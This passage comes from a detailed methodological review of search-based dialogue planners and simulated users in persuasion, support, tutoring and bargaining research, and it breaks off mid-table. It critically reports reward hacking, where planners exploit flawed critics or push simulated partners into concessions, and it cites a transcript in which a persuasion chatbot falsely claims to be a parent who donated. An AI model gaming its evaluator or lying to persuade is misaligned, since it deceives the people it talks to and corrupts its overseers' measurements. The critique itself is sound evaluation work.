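This error doesn't necessarily affect the reported success rate. If the test starts a new conversation with the chosen act and collects new answers from the critic, the average score falls back to 0.3. The lucky score remains only if the test reuses the imagined conversation, or if temperature 0 makes the new conversation identical.

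Self-play evaluation has another way to turn noise into success, because the critic checks after every turn and the conversation ends the first time it passes. If the critic wrongly reports success in 5% of checks and its errors are independent, then over eight turns

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

of conversations that solved nothing will still count as successes. This affects every method, including plain prompting, so it inflates the success rates more than the differences between them.

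Deng and colleagues checked their critic against human labels on 50 simulated conversations from each dataset. On emotional support, its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed successes, was 93.4 out of 100 when they averaged ten answers and 88.2 when they used one. Averaging helps with random errors, but accuracy on a random sample of conversations is weak evidence of accuracy on the ones a search will pick. If a critic wrongly marks 5% of unsolved conversations as solved, a search that examines ten independent unsolved conversations has a 40% chance of finding at least one such error, and it will then favour that conversation.

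A systematic flaw in the critic is more serious because, like a bias in the simulated user, it doesn't shrink with more samples. Suppose the critic counts gratitude as recovery. Reassurance is really worth 0.2, but the critic gives it 0.6 because patients say thank you. It correctly scores practical advice at 0.4. The search will choose reassurance, and a larger search will only find replies that elicit more thanks. The measured success rate will also rise, because the same critic judges success. This is known in machine learning as reward hacking, and it also led the bargaining system of He, Chen and colleagues to repeat its price until its simulated partner gave in.

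Researchers could separate luck from a flaw in the critic by scoring finished transcripts again. If the success rate falls when the same critic rescores them, the difference was luck. If it falls further with a different judge or a group of people, the critic has a flaw that the planner has exploited. Neither He, Liao and colleagues nor Wang, Zhang and colleagues report such a check. For emotional support, a flaw seems the better explanation, because the critic in the printed transcripts counts patients as cured when they are only ready to begin.

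### When search stops helping

He, Liao and colleagues varied how often DPDP searches. In emotional support conversations, success rose steadily, from 90% without search to 97% with search on about half of turns and 99% with search on all of them. In tutoring, it rose from 94.7% without search to 98.2% with search on about half of turns, then fell to 97.3% with search on all of them. They call this overthinking and conclude that too much search can harm a simple task. However, the drop is a single conversation, 110 successes instead of 111. The students also needed slightly more turns with search than without it. The data show that more search stopped helping, but they are too weak to show that it did harm.

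The prior mattered much more. On tutoring, search succeeded in 97% of cases with the trained model's prior, 77% with equal probabilities for every act, and 75% with a prior obtained by prompting GPT-3.5, as GDP-Zero does. The trained model reached 95% without any search. Plain prompting, with neither search nor training, reached 69%, so search with the prompted prior solved only seven more of the 113 cases. Most of DPDP's advantage in tutoring therefore came from the small model's training. Search contributed to that training by choosing the acts in the practice conversations, but the first stage, which used only recorded tutoring, had already brought the model to 89%.

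On emotional support, the prior hardly made a difference. Search succeeded in 98% of cases with equal probabilities and in 97% to 99% with the trained models. He, Liao and colleagues suggest this is because a supporter often has several good options, while a student who asks a question usually needs a hint. A critic that is easy to satisfy would produce the same pattern, because the search could then succeed with almost any prior.

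### What annotators thought of the transcripts

All three groups asked people to compare transcripts, which provides a check on the critic. These people didn't take part in the conversations.

Deng and colleagues had three annotators compare PPDPP with three prompting methods on 100 conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that PPDPP won and lost overall, and the rest were ties.

| PPDPP against | Emotional support | Bargaining |
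|---|---|---|
| Ask-an-Expert, which first prompts for an expert's advice | 34% won, 24% lost | 31% won, 18% lost |
| ProCoT, which first analyses the conversation's progress | 30% won, 11% lost | 27% won, 21% lost |
| ICL-AIF, which revises its approach after simulated conversations | 29% won, 22% lost | 62% won, 4% lost |

The annotators agreed with the critic that PPDPP was better, but they judged many pairs a tie. With about 100 comparisons, a lead of 34 to 24 or 29 to 22 could be due to chance. The annotators preferred Ask-an-Expert for comforting the patient, by 27% to 14%, though it did much worse on suggestions.

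Three annotators compared 50 emotional support conversations from DPDP with PPDPP's and preferred DPDP overall, but they read the version of DPDP without search. No annotator in that study assessed the conversations behind the 99.2% success rate, which He, Liao and colleagues themselves called unrealistic.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues' annotators compared NRPA-GD's two search levels and preferred level 2 overall. In emotional support, level 2 expressed more empathy, while level 1 gave more concrete suggestions. He, Liao and colleagues had attributed DPDP's win to the opposite pattern, more advice and less empathy. Either the two groups of annotators valued different things, or the overall judgment depended on something the narrower questions didn't cover.

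### Does search help stronger models?

GPT-3.5 negotiated poorly and tutored inconsistently, so a planner had plenty to improve. A newer model may already choose sensible acts without one. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with plain prompting and with PPDPP and DialogXpert, two of the planners that don't search during the conversation. A DeepSeek model played the user and judged the completed conversations, so GPT-5.5 wasn't judging its own performance. Each task had 100 test cases.

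| Method | Emotional support score (0 to 1) | Valid promises to donate | Bargaining score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain prompting | 0.601 | 45% | 0.484 |
| GPT-5.5 with PPDPP | 0.585 | 43% | 0.489 |
| GPT-5.5 with DialogXpert | 0.603 | 45% | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-14B, plain prompting | 0.539 | 39% | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained by Ma and colleagues | 0.624 | 46% | 0.491 |

The planners made no clear difference to GPT-5.5's results. On 100 cases, a donation rate of 45% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance. In 2023, by contrast, PPDPP more than doubled GPT-3.5's sale-to-list ratio. The success rates are also far from 100%. The simulated users, the scoring and the model all differ from the earlier tests, and any of these could be the reason.

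Training still helped the much smaller Qwen model and brought it level with GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues trained it with the same kind of simulated user that they used in the test, so some of its gain may not carry over to other users. Five graduate students compared its transcripts with those of GPT-5.5. They found its charity appeals significantly more persuasive than those of GPT-5.5 with plain prompting, although the two models obtained promises at almost the same rate. They rated GPT-5.5's replies with plain prompting as more natural in both persuasion and bargaining.

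None of these methods searches a tree before each reply. No known study tests dialogue search on a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether search still helps such a model. A fair test would give the model the same amount of computation with and without search, because it could instead use the computation for 30 search calls to reason longer or to draft 30 replies and choose the best.

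Reasoning models may already do some of this lookahead in the text they write before answering. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that models considered while playing four-in-a-row. The models looked fewer moves ahead than people do, and the depth of their search explained nothing about how well they played beyond what its breadth already explained. An external search could supply the missing depth, but each additional turn of lookahead in a conversation depends on another guess about how the person will reply, whereas the rules of four-in-a-row determine exactly what each move does.

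## How closely simulated users resemble people

A planner uses a simulated user to predict how the other person will reply. Researchers can check these predictions by putting people and simulated users in the same situation and comparing what they do. Most of these comparisons involve customer service or general help from a chatbot, where the user wants the system to succeed. A person asked for money may want the system to fail, so these studies are only indirect evidence about persuasion.

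### People and language models as customers

τ-bench is a test of customer service agents that normally uses a simulated customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead. Each participant received a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers.

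The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The second figure is the highest of 31 results, so luck may explain part of the gap. But if every simulator matched the human rate and attempted each task once, the highest result would be only about 71%. The agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

Simulated customers were easier to serve. GPT-4o used polite wording in 49% of its messages, while people did so in 15% of theirs. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might say only that they needed help with a return. People were also more likely to use accusing language. Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviours with word lists and text patterns, so the percentages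 are approximate.

They also combined six measures into a score from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, one covers how often the agent succeeds, and one covers how the customer rates the agent afterwards. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

A simulator can behave unlike people and still predict how often the agent will succeed. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the simulated user differed from the human rates by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between two groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a slightly better overall score than GPT-4o, but the agent's success rates with it differed from the human rates by 17.2 points.

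In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri and colleagues examined demographic disparities in τ-bench's shopping tasks and concluded that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou and colleagues found that simulators given a profile of the user agreed better with human evaluations of chatbots.

### Coding and writing

A group of simulated users should also vary as much as a group of real ones. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* with 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They gave each user's goal to 24 simulators, which pursued it in new conversations.

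A language model then described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Mehri and colleagues sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one. To check the clusters, they showed 15 annotators sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The annotators picked out the odd one 87% of the time.

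On the resulting measure, 0 means the two groups have the same mix of behaviours. Two groups of real users differed by 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. The closest simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.25 there and by 0.47 on writing. UserLM-8b was closer on writing, at 0.41, but its developers had trained it on the same collection of conversations. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people. For example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was closer than one with 70 billion.

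Simulators came fairly close to people in how they made requests and gave background, but differed more in style and dialogue acts. The dialogue acts matter most to a planner because the search follows a different branch after an agreement, a question or a refusal.

The results also depend on the task. On coding, HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to simulate people, resembled real users about as closely as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but it scored only 46.9 out of 100 in the customer service test. Zhou and colleagues suspect that such specialised models struggle to follow the detailed instructions for a customer's role.

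### What an assistant learns from simulated users

PPDPP and several other planners learn from conversations with a simulated user, so they could learn the wrong lessons if that user is unrealistic. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play the role, as in most dialogue planners. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots.

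In the main test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance, and the one trained with the fine-tuned model in 58.1% (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

Suh and colleagues then had each assistant talk to several simulated users, while language models scored the conversations out of 100.

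| How the assistant was trained | Score with the plain role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| With the plain role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| With role-playing users that had personas | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| With the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

All three kinds of training look about equally good when the plain role-playing model is the test user. But with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the plain role-player falls almost ten points behind the best one. Researchers who test a planner with the same simulated user that trained it would miss this kind of weakness.

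### Simulated people who resist

Simulated users have a harder role in persuasion and bargaining, because they have to resist the other speaker. In *Strength Lies in Differences!*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) created 300 simulated users for each of these two tasks. Each had a persona and ways of resisting like those UP-NRPA later adopted.

Simulated users with different personalities and decision styles vary widely in how easily they are persuaded, which a single generic persuadee would hide. PPDPP obtained a promise to donate from 53% of users with a "behavioural" decision style but only 12% of those high in neuroticism. It succeeded with 47% of users high in openness and 18% of agreeable users, which is odd because one might expect agreeable people to be among the easiest to persuade.

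To compare their simulated users with people, Zhang and colleagues had five experts hold 50 conversations with simulated users and 50 with ten real users. Two annotators then compared the replies and found the simulated one more natural in 45% of single-turn comparisons and the human one more natural in 18%. Over several turns, the figures were 34% and 15%. This preference is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the simulator is reliable, because annotators would have preferred each kind of reply about equally often if the two were alike. The test favors fluent replies that follow instructions, whereas real people are often terse, vague or inconsistent.

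*Simulating Before Planning* (He and Liu, 2025) tested whether simulated users stay in character. Its 16 charity personas combine income, compassion, decision style and how hard the person is to persuade. Three annotators read 80 conversations and judged that the simulated person's messages fitted the persona's income and decision style in 96% of cases each, and its level of compassion in 100%. In emotional support, the figures ranged from 85% for extraversion to 98% for neuroticism. Drift therefore seems a small problem in conversations of up to ten turns. But a simulated user can match its description and still behave unrealistically, because a real person on a low income may react differently from the model's portrayal of one.

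Simulated persuadees can start acting as the persuader. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) includes a charity conversation in which the persuader asks how much the other person would like to give. The simulated persuadee replies, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" and explains how many children the money would feed. The software nevertheless labels this reply as a donation amount, so it would count as progress in a training run.

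Whether simulated people give in sooner than real ones depends heavily on the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a plainly prompted model got a promise from 9% of simulated persuadees. In PersuasionForGood, 54% of real persuadees donated after talking to a human persuader. The persuaders differ, but the gap gives little reason to think the simulated people were too easy to persuade.

The simulated sellers in UP-NRPA's bargaining test seem to concede far too much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report a deal in 97.9% of negotiations with GPT-4o-mini and a sale-to-list ratio of 0.91, or 0.93 counting only completed deals. At 0.93, a seller who wants $100 and a buyer who hopes to pay $70 would settle on about $72. These sellers had instructions to resist, yet they conceded more than the ordinary sellers in the NRPA-GD test, where the ratio was 0.64. The planner was also different and received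 a description of each seller, which may partly explain the higher ratio. Even so, a human seller who could wait for other buyers would rarely concede almost the entire gap.

### One planner, several success rates

Published success rates for charity persuasion vary so much between papers that which of two methods scores higher can depend on the paper. The table compares four papers. One of them, *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024), introduced a planner called LDPP. A dash means that the planner wasn't tested.

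| Planner | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | He, Liao and colleagues, 2024 | He and Liu, 2025 (preliminary test) | Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 46.0% with ChatGPT, 63.0% with a small Qwen model | – | 46.8% |
| ProCoT | 18.3% | 40.0% | 57.5% | 54.3% |
| GDP-Zero | 24.7% | – | – | 32.8% |
| PPDPP | 32.3% | 74.5% | 58.8% | 46.3% |
| TRIP | 55.3% | – | – | 49.5% |
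| LDPP | – | 79.5% | – | 79.5% |
| UP-NRPA, level 2 | – | – | – | 100% |

GDP-Zero more than doubles the success rate in the first column but appears worse than no planning in the last. The 15-point gain in the first column comes from 300 conversations per planner and is too large to be chance. GDP-Zero's search simulates a user without a persona, so it may plan badly for users with strong personalities. That can't fully explain the difference between the columns, because the simulated users had personas in both tests.

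Wang, Zhang and colleagues credit the 32.8% to Yu and colleagues, whose paper contains no success rate of this kind. The figure probably comes from He and Liu's work on their planner, UDP. The table in the UP-NRPA paper lists UDP and two reduced versions of it next to the older planners. All nine success rates in this group also fit a total of 400 conversations, the number that five runs with He and Liu's 80 test profiles would produce. This is an inference, and the figures for PPDPP and ProCoT don't match He and Liu's preliminary test. If those figures are also He and Liu's, they would have to come from a later test.

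The 79.5% for LDPP matches its original paper, but the conditions differ. He, Liao and colleagues followed PPDPP's test procedure, in which the simulated person has no persona, but raised the threshold for success. Their critic scores a refusal as −1, a neutral answer as −0.5, a positive one as 0.1 and a promise to donate as 1, then averages ten answers. PPDPP required an average above 0.1, so one promise and nine positive answers would count as success (0.19). The new threshold is 0.6, which takes at least six promises.

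UP-NRPA's 100% comes from another test, in which GPT-4o-mini played both the persuader and a persuadee with a persona. The planner could rehearse the conversation with that same persona before sending a message. Success rose with more rehearsal, from 75% with five rollouts to 97% with 20. Some of this increase could come from keeping the luckiest rollout, as in the other NRPA-GD results. It is also unclear how many conversations these rates are based on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a test set of 100 cases, but a whole number of successes out of 100 can't give the 97.47% in their table.

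The same approach reached a 100% success rate in emotional support, taking 2.8 to 3.8 turns on average. With Qwen2.5-14B, it also closed a deal in every bargaining dialogue, with a sale-to-list ratio of 0.69 at level 2. With GPT-4o-mini, it closed slightly fewer deals but got a much better ratio of 0.91. Since the same model played both buyer and seller, it is unclear whether GPT-4o-mini bargains harder as a buyer or concedes more as a seller.

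### How an unrealistic reply affects the search

One wrong guess about a user's reply can change a planner's decision. Suppose a woman prefers to give to a local food bank, but the model predicts that an emotional appeal will make her eager to help. That reply becomes part of the simulated history, so when the system proposes a donation in the next simulated exchange, the woman already sounds eager and agrees. The critic gives the conversation a high score, and backpropagation adds it to the average for the emotional appeal. The search tries the appeal again, and the system eventually sends it to the real woman, who says she would rather give locally.

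The risk grows with every turn. If one simulated reply in ten is unlike anything the person would say, the chance that an imagined conversation contains no such reply after d exchanges is

0.9ᵈ.

The share of simulated conversations that have not gone wrong is 66% after four exchanges and 43% after eight. Values run from −1 to 1, so in the worst case, the 34% that go wrong within four exchanges could shift a dialogue act's average value by 2 × 0.34 = 0.68. The actual error is usually far smaller because some mistakes cancel out. But in GDP-Zero's worked example, the average values of the logical and emotional appeals differed by only 0.17, so an error just over a quarter of the worst case could reverse the choice.

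A planner doesn't need accurate values to choose well, as long as they put the acts in the right order. Let V(a) be the true value of act a and b(a) the simulator's error, so that the search estimates

V̂(a) = V(a) + b(a).

A better act A stays ahead of a worse act B as long as

V(A) − V(B) > b(B) − b(A).

The search still picks the best act if the simulated user overestimates the value of every act by the same amount. Suppose a credibility appeal is truly worth 0.30 and an emotional appeal 0.20. If the simulator adds 0.25 to both, their estimated values are 0.55 and 0.45, and the search still picks the credibility appeal. If it adds 0.10 to the credibility appeal and 0.30 to the emotional appeal, the estimates are 0.40 and 0.50, and the search picks the worse act.

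A simulated user who is equally generous towards every option can still distort the search if it agrees to nearly everything. All the estimated values are then close to 1, so the choice between them depends on random noise. This also hides the disadvantage of asking too early, because the simulated user agrees as readily on the first turn as on the fifth.

These conditions concern an average over many people. A simulator can rank two acts correctly on average and still rank them wrongly for a large minority of people. More realistic personas could help, provided the planner can tell what kind of person it is talking to.

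### Making simulated users more realistic

Varied personas are the most common remedy. Zhang and colleagues trained their planner, TRIP, with 40 of them. Before each turn, a language model predicts what the user wants and may do next, and a small trained model uses these predictions to choose an act. TRIP obtained promises in 55% of charity conversations, compared with 44% for a version trained with a single simulated user and 51% for a version without the predictions, so varying the simulated users contributed more than the predictions did. But the test users came from the same 20 categories of persona as the training users, which favours TRIP. Zhang and colleagues also report that TRIP did better than PPDPP and plain prompting in a small test with 20 crowdworkers.

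One conversation printed in TRIP shows a risk of training this way. The simulated persuadee says she has children to support, and the chatbot answers that it is a parent too and has given $100 to the charity. Both of the chatbot's claims are false, but the test measures only whether the person agrees, so a planner isn't penalized for such lies.

Evidence that personas make simulated users more like people is weaker. In Suh and colleagues' automated tests, training with personas was better than training with the plain role-player, but it wasn't clearly better than simply starting the simulated conversation with a real user's first message. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on differences they had found between people and simulators, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in the agent's success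 rate rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

Real people also arrive without a written persona, so UDP tries to infer one during the conversation. It refines random noise into an estimate of the person's traits, then predicts how they would react to each strategy. In the UP-NRPA table, UDP succeeds in 60% of charity conversations, compared with 50% for TRIP. The test shows this advantage only with simulated people, whose traits a language model may express more plainly than a real person would.

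Training simulators on what real people wrote has the best evidence so far, since Suh and colleagues found a benefit with human participants. A larger fine-tuned simulator also produced better assistants, while a larger role-playing simulator had no clear effect. Much less data is available for persuasion. Suh and colleagues could draw on a million chatbot conversations, whereas PersuasionForGood has 1,017 conversations, all between paid workers. A simulator trained on PersuasionForGood would learn how people answer another person, which might differ from how they answer a chatbot.

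Combining simulators may help when they fail in different ways. Mehri and colleagues found that a mixture of two simulators with complementary behaviour came closer to real users than either did alone. A planner could draw simulated replies from several models and favour acts that work with all of them, though this wouldn't remove errors they all share.

A simulator can also follow an agenda, as the restaurant-booking simulators did, while a language model supplies the wording. Zeng and colleagues use this approach to generate training conversations. They penalise the persuader when a persuadee agrees and then changes their mind, which is sensible because many people in PersuasionForGood broke their promises. They report fewer changes of mind and slightly higher donations, but these results come from simulated conversations, with trained models predicting the rewards. The role reversal in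 their own example shows that an agenda doesn't guarantee sensible replies.

Developers can instead train a model to stay in character. The closest evidence comes from CoSER-8B, a model trained to role-play literary characters, which scored 67.2 in Zhou and colleagues' customer service test, below many general-purpose models. He and Liu found that simulated persuadees already follow their descriptions closely, so better consistency would probably not solve the larger problem of whether the descriptions lead to realistic behaviour.

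### Learning from recorded conversations

LDPP trains on recorded conversations instead of simulated users, and it doesn't need a hand-written list of dialogue acts. One network turns each message from a persuader or supporter into a mixture of 24 learned patterns, and a language model reconstructs the message from that mixture and the conversation so far. If the reconstruction is good, the mixture has captured what kind of move the message is, without a human label.

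ChatGPT then scores how well each recorded conversation is going after every turn. The planner first learns to imitate moves from turns with good scores. In the last stage, it gives each recorded move a weight of

exp(τ(Q − V)),

where Q is the estimated value of the move, V is the typical value at that point in the conversation, and τ controls how strongly the difference counts. If τ is 2, a move that is 0.5 better than usual gets a weight of 2.7, and one that is 0.5 worse gets 0.37.

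Planning from recorded conversations avoids invented replies that no one would give, but the records only show what followed the moves persuaders made, not what would have followed other moves. The planner can also treat a correlation in the records as a cause. In PersuasionForGood, for example, explaining how to donate is linked to actual donations but may not cause them.

LDPP's charity experiment also depended on language models for its data. He, Liao and colleagues had only 817 conversations for training, so they used ChatGPT to increase the number to 5,579, which made about 85% of them synthetic. They tested LDPP with a simulated user and a critic, as in the tests of the earlier planners.

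In that test, LDPP succeeded in 79.5% of charity conversations and PPDPP in 74.5%. With 100 test cases, the difference could be due to chance. LDPP also beat ChatGPT while using a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, but that model had already beaten ChatGPT without any planner, by 63% to 46%. A quirk of the simulated persuadee or the critic seems a more likely explanation than small models being better at asking for money.

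Results for emotional support are clearer. LDPP succeeded in 90% of conversations on ExTES, an enlarged version of ESConv, compared with 56% for PPDPP. Three annotators who read 50 of these conversations preferred LDPP by 68% to 10%. For exploring people's problems, however, they preferred a model fine-tuned without a planner by 32% to 6%. He, Liao and colleagues note that LDPP tends to give advice before asking for details.

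### A validation procedure for a persuasion simulator

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. They also advise researchers to improve a simulator with one set of human conversations and test it with another.

1. Collect conversations between people and a chatbot. Give participants real money and let them decide privately afterwards how much to donate, as in PersuasionForGood. Use half of the participants to build the simulator and keep the other half for testing, so that no person appears in both groups.

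2. Compare single replies. Take the conversations from the test group, stop each one after a message from the chatbot, and have the simulator write ten replies. Ask people who don't know which replies are real to label each one as a refusal, a negative reaction, a neutral answer, a positive reaction or a promise. Compare the shares separately for every dialogue act. Two random halves of the human group show how much difference to expect by chance.

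3. Compare complete conversations. Let the same chatbot talk to the simulator and to new participants. Measure how many promise to donate, how soon they do so, how many change their minds and how many stop replying. Check whether the simulator can predict actual donations as well as promises.

4. Test whether the simulator ranks acts correctly. At a fixed point in the conversation, choose the chatbot's next act at random, for both people and simulated users. If an emotional appeal raises donations more than a credibility appeal among people, it should do so in the simulation too. To detect a difference between donation rates of 54% and 44% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

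   n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 0.10² ≈ 390

   people for each act. Comparing four acts would take about 1,550 people. A difference of 20 points would need only about 93 people per act.

5. Let a planner search with the simulator, then test it on new people. A simulator can pass the first four steps and still contain rare errors that a search will find. Randomly assign participants to the planner or to the same language model without search, and compare the real gain in donations with the simulated one. Repeat the simulated test with a different simulator that the planner has never used. If the gain disappears with people or with the second simulator, the planner has probably learned to exploit the first.

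6. Set the pass mark before collecting the test data. For example, researchers could require the simulated donation rate to be within ten points of the human one, the acts to have the same order wherever people show a clear difference, and at least half of the planner's simulated gain to appear with people. A pass applies only to the charity, population and language model in the test, so a new model or a different group of people calls for another round.

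## Trials in which people talked to the system

The most direct evidence on whether search helps a chatbot persuade people comes from a trial by Yu and colleagues. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $15 an hour to chat with a bot about Save the Children and then complete a survey. The workers knew they were talking to a chatbot.

ChatGPT wrote the messages for all three chatbots in the trial. GDP-Zero chose its dialogue acts by searching, with ten simulations per reply and a starting value of 0.25. Plain ChatGPT used the act that the model produced most often. RAP, an earlier system, followed fixed rules based on expert knowledge of persuasion.

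| Average survey answer | RAP (36 people) | Plain ChatGPT (35 people) | GDP-Zero (40 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of donating (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Increased my intention to donate (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 3.77 | 4.30 |
| Made strong arguments (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.91 | 4.28 |
| Was convincing (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.10 | 4.38 |
| Used diverse strategies (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.83 | 3.95 |
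| Was manipulative (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.96 | 2.29 |
| Was natural (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.38 |

Yu and colleagues mark GDP-Zero's ratings for donation intent, convincingness, manipulativeness and naturalness as significant at the 1% level, and its rating for argument strength at the 5% level. They do not mark the difference in donation probability as significant.

The table in the GDP-Zero paper doesn't specify the comparison chatbot or the statistical test. Ordinary two-sided t-tests comparing GDP-Zero with plain ChatGPT, based on the printed averages and standard deviations, give p-values of about 0.007 for donation intent, 0.04 for manipulativeness, 0.07 for argument strength and 0.08 for convincingness. None of GDP-Zero's advantages over the rule-based RAP reaches the 5% level on the same test. The trial is reasonable evidence that people preferred GDP-Zero to plain ChatGPT, but weak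 evidence that search works better than a good set of rules.

Donation probability is also self-reported. In PersuasionForGood, more than a third of the people who promised to donate gave nothing, so even a clear difference in the survey answers might not have meant more money donated. The trial also had no control group that chatted about something else, so it can't show how many people would have been just as willing to donate without persuasion.

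### Dropouts and slow replies

Of the 216 people who responded, 74 didn't reach or complete the survey. Yu and colleagues removed another 31 who couldn't name the charity they had discussed or who wrote fewer than three different sentences. This left 111 people, or 51%.

A third of participants left before the end of the survey. This is a more serious problem than the removal of careless answers, which was reasonable. GDP-Zero took about 35 seconds to plan each reply, so a conversation of ten turns included almost six minutes of waiting. Yu and colleagues don't report how many people left each chatbot. If the delay drove away people with little interest in the charity, those who stayed would have been more willing to donate even if the search had no effect.

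For example, suppose 72 people start with each chatbot, and 48 of them would donate regardless of what it writes. If 12 of the others quit the conversation with plain ChatGPT, 48 of the remaining 60 donate, or 80%. If 18 quit the conversation with the slower chatbot, 48 of the remaining 54 donate, or 89%. The slower chatbot's donation rate is nine percentage points higher even though it persuaded no one.

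The delay may also have annoyed people and lowered GDP-Zero's ratings. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could affect how persuasive a chatbot seems. They could have separated the effects of the search and the delay by making all three chatbots wait equally long.

### How many people the trial needed

Donation probability was 0.06 higher with GDP-Zero than with plain ChatGPT, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.23. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, no benefit or some harm.

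The number of people that each chatbot needs for a reliable test is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning that the trial would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 0.38 and a difference of 0.06,

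n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.1444 / 0.0036 ≈ 630.

With groups of 40 and 35 people, Yu and colleagues had only about an 11% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06. The trial had 80% power only for differences of around 0.24 or more. To reach that power for a difference of 0.06, they would need to recruit more than 1,200 people per chatbot if half the participants dropped out or failed the checks again.

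### What changed in the conversations

The search changed how the chatbot behaved. In turns 3 to 5, plain ChatGPT used logical appeals much more often than appeals to emotion or credibility, while GDP-Zero used all three fairly evenly. GDP-Zero also proposed a donation less often in the first five turns and more often in the next five. This could explain why people found it less manipulative, since an early request for money can seem pushy.

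These differences still don't show that looking ahead caused the better ratings. GDP-Zero also chose the best-scoring of up to three messages for its selected act, while plain ChatGPT wrote only one, so some of the improvement could have come from better wording. To test this, Yu and colleagues would have needed another chatbot that drafted several messages and picked one without planning further ahead.

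### An earlier tree search with human partners

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) tested Monte Carlo tree search with people before large language models made simulated conversations easy to generate. The chatbot argued about whether British universities should charge fees of £9,000, always taking the side the participant opposed.

Participants chose their arguments from menus, and the chatbot answered with prewritten ones. The search predicted each participant's choices using a model of people's beliefs and concerns, such as student finances or the quality of education. Hadoux and colleagues had built this model from surveys of other people. Because the search generated no text, the chatbot could run 1,000 simulations and still reply within 0.5 to 5 seconds.

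Hadoux and colleagues compared the search system with one that picked a relevant counterargument at random. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 126 people who used the search system moved an average of 0.162 towards its position, compared with 0.139 for the 119 people who used the random one. They conclude that search was better because only its users' views changed by a statistically significant amount. But this doesn't test the difference between the systems, which was 0.023. The average sizes of the changes they report imply a standard error of at least 0.035 for that difference, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

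Search helped the chatbot answer people's objections. The search system countered every argument in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for the random system. Among these complete conversations, the random system changed opinions more, by an average of 0.203 compared with 0.165 for the search system. If the random system had also completed 83% of its conversations, and its average changes for complete and incomplete conversations had stayed the same, its overall average would have been 0.17, slightly above the search system's. A simple rule to answer every objection might therefore have worked as well as search, although people who had complete conversations may have been easier to persuade.

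Published tests of later language-model planners offer less evidence about live persuasion. Zhang and colleagues tested TRIP, which doesn't use search, with 20 crowdworkers, too few to measure a modest benefit. The main results in *Broaden your SCOPE!* are cumulative rewards from a trained scoring model. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) describes tests with a simulated persuadee, after which two annotators each rated 300 conversations. The simulated persuadee became repetitive when prompted to resist, so the researchers removed its predefined ways of resisting.

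### Lookahead in negotiation

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports a stronger test of lookahead, in which neural networks negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. It compares the same system with and without rollouts, against both a simulated partner and people. The version with rollouts simulated five continuations of each of ten candidate messages.

An agent could earn up to 10 points from the items it received, and it earned none if the negotiation failed. The human partners believed they were negotiating with another person.

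| System | Score against the simulated partner | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
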